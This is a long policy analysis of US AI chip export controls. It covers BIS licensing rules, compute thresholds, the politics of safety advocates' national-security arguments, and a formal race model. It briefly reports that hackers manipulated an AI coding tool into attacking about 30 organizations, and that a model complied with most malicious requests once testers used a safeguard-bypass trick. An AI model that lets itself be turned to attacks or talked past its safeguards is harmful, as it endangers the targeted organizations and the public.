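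China's dependence on US chips gives the United States influence only if the government is prepared to cut off supply later, and meanwhile Chinese companies get the compute. A dependent customer can also see the risk of being cut off. Lutnick described the strategy on television, and Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 that summer.

Lutnick, Huang and Moolenaar did not chiefly make safety arguments. Lutnick, for example, asked for no safety tests in exchange for the H20. But either position could be part of a safety argument. Cutting China off could leave fewer companies able to train dangerous models, while keeping China dependent on American chips could let the United States later require Chinese developers to test their models as a condition of supply.

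If Chinese labs turned out to be more careful than American ones, Moolenaar would still have reason to worry about China's military, and Huang would still want to sell chips there. Their arguments would be almost the same, which suggests that those arguments are about competition rather than safety.

### What a license officer can consider

BIS classifies each item on its control list by reasons for control. Its chart has columns for chemical and biological weapons, nuclear nonproliferation, missile technology, national security, regional stability, crime control and a few others. BIS controls AI chips mainly under regional stability. It has no separate category for AI accidents or loss of control over AI.

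The law probably allows officials to refuse export licenses because a foreign lab might fail to control a dangerous model. In 2022, BIS told its officers to presume denial because of risks to national security or foreign policy, and it counted the promotion of human rights throughout the world as a foreign policy interest. If surveillance in China can count, the risk of a lab losing control of a dangerous model probably can too. Officials could add this ground, but it would not give them authority over training runs in the United States.

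For now, an officer works with the reasons that BIS has written down. Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 1,000 H200s shipped from the United States. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter has to certify that:

- the chip is below 21,000 TPP and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second;
- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them;
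- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau stay within the permitted share of US sales;
- the sale does not break the rules on military users and uses;
- the buyer will check its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access;
- an independent American laboratory will confirm the chip's specifications.

The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. None of these requirements concerns whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities or could shut one down if it misbehaved, so a Chinese lab without these safeguards can still meet the conditions with the required paperwork.

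Case-by-case review leaves the officer some discretion. If the application showed that the buyer planned to train a model for designing pathogens, the officer could presumably recommend refusal on national-security grounds. But the file may contain nothing about the model, because BIS doesn't ask for it, and the officer has no standard for how much testing would be enough. The requirement closest to a safety check is to keep unauthorized users off the chips, and it doesn't restrict what authorized users do with them.

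## Controls on who gets chips compared with controls on what chips are used for

US chip rules depend mostly on who the buyer is, so a license officer learns little about the buyer's models. Such actor-based controls apply to buyers or users, such as companies headquartered in China, because of who they are. Activity-based controls apply because of what someone does with the chips, such as a training run above a set size, whoever does it. The European Union and California have adopted activity-based rules, as the US government did for a while.

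### Actor-based rules

An actor-based rule still has to define the goods it covers. BIS lists advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 of its control list, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The classification depends mainly on TPP, for which Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

Here MAC is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each step counts as two operations. An H100 does about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does eight-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP.

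The strictest part of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, efficient chips.

The system is actor-based because BIS considers who will receive or use these chips. An American company can buy as many as it likes. One way BIS restricts other buyers is by naming organizations on the Entity List, which makes exports to them subject to a license. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reports that BIS added Megaspeed and six affiliates in November 2026 over concerns that they had diverted AI chips to China. A listed organization can easily evade the restriction by founding a new company. In September 2025, BIS tried to extend its listings to affiliates automatically,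 but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the change until November 9, 2026.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute classifies customers by where they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered, instead of by name. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. A company that moved both its own headquarters and its parent's to Singapore might not, although BIS also expects data centers to look into Chinese ownership and control.

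### Activity-based rules

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and the larger ones must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

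These thresholds trigger reports and tests but don't forbid any training run, whereas a license requirement can stop a company from getting chips at all. Amodei proposes a stronger version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified outside party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others), and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

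Some rules depend on both who the user is and what the chips are used for. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. An American customer training the same model would not have been reported. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights also combined the two approaches, using both a compute threshold and the destination of the export.

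### What the thresholds mean in chips

TPP measures how fast chips compute and FLOP measures the total amount of computation, so comparing the thresholds requires assumptions about how long the chips run and how efficiently. The November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. It is also about 215 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which each have about 3.5 times the TPP of an H100.

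At sixteen bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Suppose a customer gets 40 percent of that for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The table applies the same assumptions to larger runs.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed with 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 760 | 90 days |
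| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3,250 | 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and the 2023 order) | 32,500 | 11 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 53 years |

These results aren't very sensitive to the assumptions. If the customer got 30 or 50 percent of the chips' peak performance, the 90-day total would be 1.7 × 10^24 or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training with eight-bit numbers could double the total, because a FLOP threshold counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Even with 50 percent of peak performance and eight-bit training, the 10^26 threshold would still be at least 17 times higher than the total.

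The 2023 order asked for reports on any computing cluster that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. The capacity limit for Chinese customers is roughly 130 times lower.

So the November rule applies to fairly modest customers, though its threshold isn't trivial. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train V3, the base model for its well-known R1. An H800 is nearly the same chip as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly. A customer with 760 H100s could use the same number of chip-hours in five months. V3 came out in December 2024 and is far behind today's best models, but it was a serious achievement at the time, and its training compute was below both the EU and California thresholds.

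A training threshold applies only to developers near the frontier and, in principle, to all of them, but in practice it binds only those subject to the law that sets it. The EU can impose duties on a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, but not on one that trains and uses a model entirely inside China.

### What each design misses

Here is how the November rule and California's threshold would treat some hypothetical projects:

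| Project | November 2026 rule | California's 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A US lab trains a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model in California with poor safeguards | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model of crop diseases | License needed | Doesn't apply |
| A Chinese online shop uses the same chips to recommend products | Exempt | Doesn't apply |
| A Chinese company uses the same chips to run a model it downloaded | License needed | Doesn't apply |
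| An American group trains a small model to design toxic molecules | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A Chinese lab trains a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model at home on Chinese chips | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, unless the developer comes under California law |

The first two projects show the main weakness of controlling chips by who gets them. Such a rule leaves out dangerous work by people who are allowed to have the chips and covers harmless work by people who aren't. BIS reviews license applications for rented compute case by case, so the crop researchers might get permission, but they would have to apply and wait.

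The rule also has gaps for the companies it targets. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The threshold applies to a single data center, or to several that are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. A customer could apparently stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. Training one model across all ten would require connecting them, which might make them count as linked, but the customer could run finished models at each site separately.

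A training threshold also doesn't cover inference (running finished models), which is its largest gap. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a fragment of text), which takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. If 760 H100s run at a tenth of their top speed, they produce about 375,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,500 copies of the model to write 50 tokens a second each. Someone could use all of those copies to find weaknesses in other people's software without doing any training. BIS says its rule is meant to limit both training and running advanced models, and a limit on capacity affects both.

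Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reinforce what works, is a less clear case. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning toward the 10^26 total, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving training from the original run to a later stage. A law that counted only the first run would miss a growing share of the training that makes models more capable. Even a broad definition can miss a small model that learns from the outputs of a large one, because training the small model may take little compute.

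### The case for going by actor

The best argument for actor-based rules is that they are easier to enforce than activity-based ones. Chips are physical objects that pass through customs, and an exporter can usually find out more about a buyer than about the buyer's future training runs. The buyer's intent is even harder to observe, which was part of BIS's reason for applying its 2022 controls to all of China. Denying chips to China also doesn't require the Chinese government's help. An activity-based limit on Chinese labs would require China to enforce it or admit inspectors, and a state that wanted to break the limit would do neither.

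Critics can reply that customs checks work less well than this suggests. Nanos and colleagues estimate from supply-chain data that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Customs checks also miss rentals, because no chip crosses a border, so BIS has to depend on what data center operators know about their customers. Checking customers this way is still easier than checking what a model can do, but much harder than counting shipments.

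Uncertainty about intent also isn't necessarily a reason to restrict chips by nationality. If nobody can tell what a buyer will do, a government that fears accidents has reason to worry about every large buyer. Treating Chinese buyers differently requires believing that they are more likely to cause harm or that the harm would be worse. That belief is reasonable for military use against the United States, but it would need evidence about how careful the labs are if the concern is losing control of a model.

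The hardest argument to answer concerns a state that would not comply. Without China's agreement, an activity-based rule would restrain American and allied developers but would reach Chinese ones only when they sold abroad or used foreign data centers. People who think Chinese labs are the main danger will find that unacceptable, but those who think the first catastrophe is more likely to come from whichever lab is furthest ahead may accept it, since the largest known training run is American.

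### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Both kinds of control use amounts of compute to decide what to regulate. Gupta and Reddie argued in January 2026 that this is a mistake. They use the term *The LLM Mirage* for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute was used to build it. They argue this belief leads governments to guard the largest projects while an adversary gets what it needs from specialized data, efficient algorithms and ordinary hardware.

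Besides the small models that Ukraine's military uses, they cite a Chinese-made image dataset for training a system to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. They also cite research in which a drug-discovery AI system generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds. A training threshold low enough to cover such systems would also cover much ordinary science.

Their example of DeepSeek and Tencent, which trained state-of-the-art models on chips that complied with US export rules, is weaker. DeepSeek's H800s had essentially the same TPP as the H100, so its success is evidence that the 2022 rule left a large gap, but not strong evidence about whether compute matters.

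Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, nothing stops officials from moving a threshold when commercial priorities change. The H200 decision fits this description, since officials did not have to show that Chinese weapons programs had become less dangerous. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the decision cut the gap in TPP between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

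They would instead test what systems can do, for instance whether a model can propose a workable way to make a toxic molecule, and use the results to set the thresholds. If a dangerous task became possible on mid-tier chips, the Commerce Department would have to revise its limits. But controlling mid-tier chips means controlling the computers of a very large number of harmless users, so at some point chip controls stop being a sensible response, whatever the tests find. Officials who want to sell chips could also weaken a test as easily as they could weaken a threshold, and Gupta and Reddie concede that people may game or bias benchmarks.

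Their paper is about weapons, and they don't claim that compute is irrelevant. Their argument is least convincing against thresholds meant to prevent loss of control. That danger comes mainly from general systems that can plan and act on their own, and the most capable of these have so far needed a lot of compute. A rough measure may be good enough for this purpose, especially if it only decides which models to test. A harmless model above Amodei's threshold would have to be tested, while a harmless project that fails an export rule may get no chips.

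In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues defend training thresholds, adding that a regulator can know a run's size before the model exists. Tests of a finished model come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But Ramiah and colleagues admit that any fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year for the same result, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve what used to take 10^26. They suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

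### Which safety aims each design can serve

Rules on who gets chips work well for keeping dangerous capabilities from a particular government or group that is likely to misuse them. They can do little about accidents or loss of control in general, because they don't restrict labs that are allowed to have chips, which include most of the leading ones. They might help indirectly if denying chips to China gave American labs time to be careful.

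Activity-based rules can address accidents at any frontier lab the law can reach. They are also the natural basis for pacing, since a limit on training could slow all of these labs at once. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's release, but a model can do damage inside the company before then. Ramiah and colleagues would stop the training run itself. Neither plan would help much against a small group with a small, specialized model.

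### Converting one design into the other

Controls on who gets chips and controls on what chips are used for rely on many of the same tools. Ramiah and colleagues list export controls, customer checks and chip registries among the tools for enforcing a worldwide cap on training. A cloud company that can check where its customers have their headquarters can also record how many chips each one rents and for how long, which gives an upper bound on the size of any training run done on those chips.

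To use the November 2026 rule to prevent anyone from doing an unapproved run of 10^26 FLOP, a regulator would drop the headquarters test and raise the threshold. If nine months is the longest sensible run, about 10,700 H100s are enough to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be around 170 million TPP, or 14 times the present one. But many companies rent or own that many chips to serve their users. The regulator would need a way to tell those companies from the ones training new models, and the on-chip meters that might do this are still immature.

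BIS has already taken a small step in this direction. Its exemption for product recommendations depends on use, so a data center relying on it needs a way to know that its Chinese customer is recommending products and not training a language model. If data centers can check this for Chinese customers, they could do something similar for others. The legal step would be harder, since Congress would have to give BIS authority over American companies training models in the United States.

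Controls on what chips are used for are easier to convert into controls on who gets them than the reverse. A government that requires everyone to report large training runs could start refusing permission to companies from one country, using the same forms and inspectors. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies already covered only foreign customers. Developers in China would have reason to expect such a change, so it would be hard to convince them that even a neutral reporting rule is a safety measure.

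## How AI safety advocates came to use national-security arguments

Many people who worry about AI catastrophes support chip controls that don't restrict American labs, in the hope that a large lead would give those labs time to be careful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the best known of them. Critics think that he and others helped persuade the US government to race China, and that some of them profit from it.

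Besides advocates' public statements, the evidence includes records of jobs and grants, which show who had access to officials. Former officials can also describe how the government reached a decision, but they speak with hindsight and may want credit for it.

### Amodei and Anthropic, 2017 to 2026

Amodei warned about a US–China race in 2017, but in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he favored an "entente strategy". He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes it, allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a superior military.

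Amodei soon argued for stronger controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser (OODA Loop, *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*). Then DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at lower cost, and some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), saying that the controls were slowing Chinese companies and that DeepSeek's models were less impressive given how much later they came out.

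In February 2025 Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei how he had gone from warning about races to supporting export controls. "The two things aren't really opposed," Amodei replied. He said he still worried about a race in which the two countries were equally matched. So his fear was the same as in 2017, but he now hoped to avoid a close race by getting well ahead.

Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, gave the Senate a different emphasis that December, urging a Foreign Relations subcommittee to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan had used the same phrase in September 2022, when Chhabra was on his White House staff. Most of Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) is about American power and Chinese authoritarianism. Safety comes up mainly in the last of its four recommendations, for voluntary standards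 that could include testing models before release and publishing the results. Chhabra didn't tell the senators that a close race might make American labs careless.

He did describe one serious case of misuse. Hackers working for the Chinese state had manipulated Anthropic's own coding tool into attacking about 30 organizations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But the hackers used an American model, so stricter controls on chips wouldn't have stopped them.

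Amodei discussed the two concerns together in a January 2026 essay. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The measures he listed included chip controls, safety research and transparency rules.

### The safety argument in Anthropic's *2028*

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which the company published in May, contrasts a future in which the United States has a commanding lead with one in which China is only a few months behind. Much of the paper is about what the Chinese Communist Party might do with the best AI, such as automating repression. Its argument about safety is much shorter and goes roughly as follows:

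1. If Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.
2. Chinese labs have the talent to keep up but lack compute. They stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs.
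3. If the United States and its allies close off these routes, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.
4. A lead that large would avoid a neck-and-neck race and give democracies time to set rules.
5. It would also make China more likely to cooperate on safety.

The first step is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't give an example of an American lab that skipped tests because of a Chinese one. American labs also compete with each other, so a lead over China would remove only part of the pressure to rush. In Anthropic's good scenario, all the leading labs are American, and OpenAI could still rush a model out because Google was about to release one.

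The third step is a forecast of what tighter controls could achieve, and it depends on how much existing controls have achieved. Anthropic estimated the American lead in May 2026 to be "at least several months", so it was hoping for a large change in less than two years.

The fourth step has the biggest gap, because the paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI, but nothing that would require an American lab to use its lead to test more or slow down. Amodei has separately called for mandatory testing and a slower pace at the frontier, which would help fill the gap if the government agreed.

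At the fifth step, Chinese leaders who fell further behind might bargain, but they might instead put more money into their own chips and refuse to talk until they had caught up. Anthropic doesn't say what the United States would offer them in return for cooperation. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country takes steps to defend itself, another sees them as aggression, and both end up arming. That criticism is about his earlier writing, but the May paper doesn't discuss the problem either.

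Anthropic offers better evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Labs may run tests they don't publish, and these figures are weak evidence of which lab is more likely to lose control of a model. But Chinese labs have often published their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

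This suggests a simpler argument for a lead, one that doesn't depend on American labs slowing down. If the release of a freely available model with dangerous hacking skills is delayed by a year, defenders have that year to prepare. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The delay would help less against engineered pathogens, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to produce than software patches.

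### The people who designed the controls

Amodei's public arguments from 2024 on came too late to influence the controls of October 2022. Most of the people who could have influenced those controls were already in government.

Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026), which draws on interviews with former officials, gives the most detailed account. Many of Biden's top technology advisers had developed their ideas at places like Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had worked on proposals for chip export controls since the first Trump administration. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, took a senior White House job on technology and national security. Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the National Security Council's technology team. He and Chris McGuire, who had been research director at the National Security Commission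 on Artificial Intelligence, led the search for chokepoints in the supply chain and legal ways to use them.

A WIRED investigation, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, traces the key work to largely the same group. Citing the investigation, Transformer names Matheny, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, and adds that Matheny once researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

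There is good evidence that CSET's research affected policy. When critics inside and outside the government objected that China would make its own chips, supporters of the controls could cite findings by CSET and the commission that China lacked the expertise to build the necessary equipment. Helen Toner said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that from the beginning the center did more than publish research. Like most think tanks, CSET was trying to influence policy.

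It is much weaker evidence that the controls were a safety policy. The former officials told the Carnegie Endowment that they wanted to slow China's technological progress, and that the Pentagon feared the Chinese military was catching up. They also described technology restrictions as essential for winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. AI safety, as a topic to discuss with China, came up only late in the administration.

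Even the AGI motive may partly reflect hindsight. Transformer dates much of the administration's concern about AGI to the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when ideas such as a sudden takeoff in AI abilities became popular in Washington. But senior officials had approved the approach to chips in the summer of 2021, and an initial plan for the controls was ready later that year. Some of the advisers were probably thinking about AGI by then, since they assumed that AI's abilities would grow rapidly with computing power and that small restrictions imposed early would have large effects later. It seems less likely that AGI persuaded everyone else. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Biden thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

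Many people with no connection to AI safety also supported the controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress welcomed them and that Republicans wanted more. Safety advocates may have supplied some of the expertise and made the controls better targeted, but a hawkish Congress would probably have pushed for similar controls without them.

### Open Philanthropy's money and CSET's views on China

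Critics also point to funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and is now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed people working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which its founder and former chief executive joined in 2025.

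These links show that one foundation helped many people get policymakers in Washington to listen to them, but not what the foundation wanted those people to say about China. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article criticizing the network. Open Philanthropy has therefore funded some of the arguments both for and against denial.

People in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to do good and has supplied many AI safety researchers, remember CSET in different ways. Some say it was known for trying to calm fears about China. Its early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed, and its supporters hoped correcting the mistake would make an arms race less likely. Others think the export controls themselves were clearly hawkish. One recalls that everything they wrote on the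 controls was about beating China in AI.

Both sides could be right, since a researcher can believe that China is well behind and also want to keep it there. Evidence that China depended on foreign chipmaking equipment would have supported both conclusions, because it made China look less threatening and controls look more likely to work.

Some supporters apparently took a position between the two, favoring export controls because they set China back without speeding up American AI. This position is closer to the safety rationale than Anthropic's *2028* is, since it aims to slow at least part of the world's progress toward dangerous systems. Anthropic wants to hold China back while American companies keep improving their models and spreading them worldwide.

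### *When the Chips are Down*

*When the Chips are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, 2026) examines how people used the idea of a race. It traces the idea through the tech industry's public arguments and compares those arguments with the policies companies were asking for. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, divides this history into several periods.

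The fear that the United States would fall behind China in AI began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defense contractors then used the same fear to argue for more military spending on AI. It became an argument for chip controls under Biden and for selling American technology as widely as possible under Trump.

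Companies have used a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to it, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

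The safety advocates are therefore a small part of a much larger group. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Anyone who accepts this claim from Amodei also accepts the main premise of Altman's case against particular AI regulations.

It's harder to tell how well the argument worked. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. But a senior White House official told the Carnegie Endowment that, apart from the 2022 law subsidizing American chipmaking, the argument "didn't tend to move people that much" in Congress. Export controls may have been an exception, because the administration could impose them without a vote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an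 AI Race* (2026) points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, so it hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

Liu's article wrongly says the October 2022 controls covered model weights, which the government first tried to control in January 2025. The error makes the original policy look more like a response to fears about advanced models than it was.

The researchers also argue that the race is largely an American idea. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is about using AI throughout the economy. Beijing hasn't pooled the country's compute for one large project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

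This criticism only partly undermines Anthropic's argument about close races. An American lab might hurry because DeepSeek is three months behind, whatever Beijing's plans are. But if the Chinese government isn't trying to build AGI first, letting it have more chips is less dangerous, and the benefit of restricting them is less likely to justify provoking it.

### Are export controls AI safety?

Safety advocates disagree among themselves about this. Zilan Qian, in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, objected to American researchers who presented their work on controls to Chinese people as if everyone concerned about AI would naturally support it. She quoted a saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that where people sit determines what they think. In her view, calling a policy against China "safety" makes it harder to promote real safety work there.

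A reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, accepts much of her account of how Americans behave but rejects her conclusion. It mainly argues that the risk of catastrophe grows as more people control powerful AI, and that export controls keep that number down. People who agree that the number should be small can still disagree about who should be included. The reply therefore advises Americans not to expect Chinese researchers' help, but insists that the controls make everyone safer anyway. It compares the controls to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on nuclear power safety.

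The comparison between chip controls and nuclear non-proliferation is imperfect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids American allies such as Germany and Japan from building nuclear weapons, and inspectors check that they comply. US chip controls place no such limit on American labs, several of which are trying to build the most powerful AI in the world. If the concern is the number of developers, it would make sense to restrict some American labs too.

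The reply also proposes broadening the definition of AI safety to include human rights abuses by governments that use AI. Controls on an authoritarian state would then count as safety measures almost by definition. Preventing such abuses is a good reason for controls, but it's different from preventing accidents, and calling both "safety" creates the confusion that Qian complained about.

The two are closer on policy than their titles suggest. The reply concedes that it isn't clear why safety requires limiting China's frontier models now, since current models seem well below the level it would call dangerous. It suggests refusing to sell China chips but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The US government has since instead allowed some sales of H200 chips and restricted large rentals.

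The H200 decision started a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk post. A user called alesziegler had seen many people they respected say that easing the controls was very bad for humanity, but couldn't make sense of their reasons. Supporters of controls reply that China would agree to a joint pause only if it expected to lose a race, so the United States shouldn't give up its main advantage before there is a treaty.

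That reply makes sense only for someone who would give up the controls in exchange for a treaty. Chinese officials can't easily tell that person from someone who wants a permanent American lead, especially when both support the same controls before the same committees.

### Belief, allies and money

Safety advocates may use national-security arguments because they believe them, because they need allies, or because they or their companies benefit. All three reasons could apply to the same person.

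There is decent evidence that Anthropic's national-security arguments are sincere. Amodei has worried about races since before the company existed, and his reasoning about close races is coherent, though parts of it lack evidence. Chhabra was working on chip controls years before he joined Anthropic. In September 2025, the company stopped serving businesses majority-owned by companies from China and certain other places, wherever those businesses operate. Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of near-term profit, though he didn't say how much money was involved. The restriction may also have protected Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models.

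The search for allies best explains the differences between audiences. On a podcast for people interested in China and technology, Amodei talked about the danger of a close race. In the Senate ten months later, his company talked mainly about beating the Chinese Communist Party. The op-ed with Pottinger also fits this explanation, since a former Trump official could reach Republicans who might ignore an argument about AI risk. People often choose reasons their listeners care about, and doing so isn't necessarily dishonest. But allies who want only to beat China have no reason to support the later steps of the safety argument, in which American labs use their lead to be careful.

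Commercial interest is harder to measure. Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models and needs the same scarce chips that Chinese labs want, so all three recommendations in *2028* would probably help its business. Chhabra also asked Congress to consider making other American AI companies restrict Chinese customers, which would keep those companies from taking business that Anthropic had turned away. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the idea of an arms race brings American AI firms government patronage.

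Some people have gained more directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, data centers and energy companies and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may well have believed what he wrote, since a sincere person might also invest in their own forecast.

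Nvidia's opposition to the controls fits its interests as well as Anthropic's support fits Anthropic's, so if self-interest discredited one company's view, it would discredit the other's too. A more useful test is whether a company supports a policy that would cost it money and doesn't hurt China. The clearest example would be binding limits on the company's own training runs.

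## What formal models of races say about denying a rival compute

Anthropic's case for a large American lead depends on the idea that a close race makes developers careless. Researchers have studied this idea mathematically since at least 2013. In the simplest model, denying a rival compute makes a disaster less likely only if it multiplies the gap between the two sides by more than it multiplies their enmity. In some later models, being moderately ahead of a hostile rival is more dangerous than being level with it.

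### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

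A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival, so the team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. The leader's safety level can be worked out as follows:

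1. The leader chooses safety *s*. To beat the leader's score, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *g*.
2. If the laggard does this, it wins and can expect a payoff of about *s* − *g*.
3. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the laggard can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The two payoffs are equal when *s* − *g* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *g* / *e*.

If the leader took more care than this, the laggard would cut corners and overtake it, while taking less care would add risk for no benefit. Safety can't exceed 1, so a leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for teams that know each other's capability.

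For example, suppose the gap is 0.2, so the laggard would have to accept a chance of disaster 20 percentage points higher than the leader's to draw level. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it cuts corners to win (0.4 − 0.2) or stays behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake.

Now suppose the leader's government denies the laggard chips:

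| Effect of denial | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Gap doubles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Gap doubles, enmity rises by half | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 47% |
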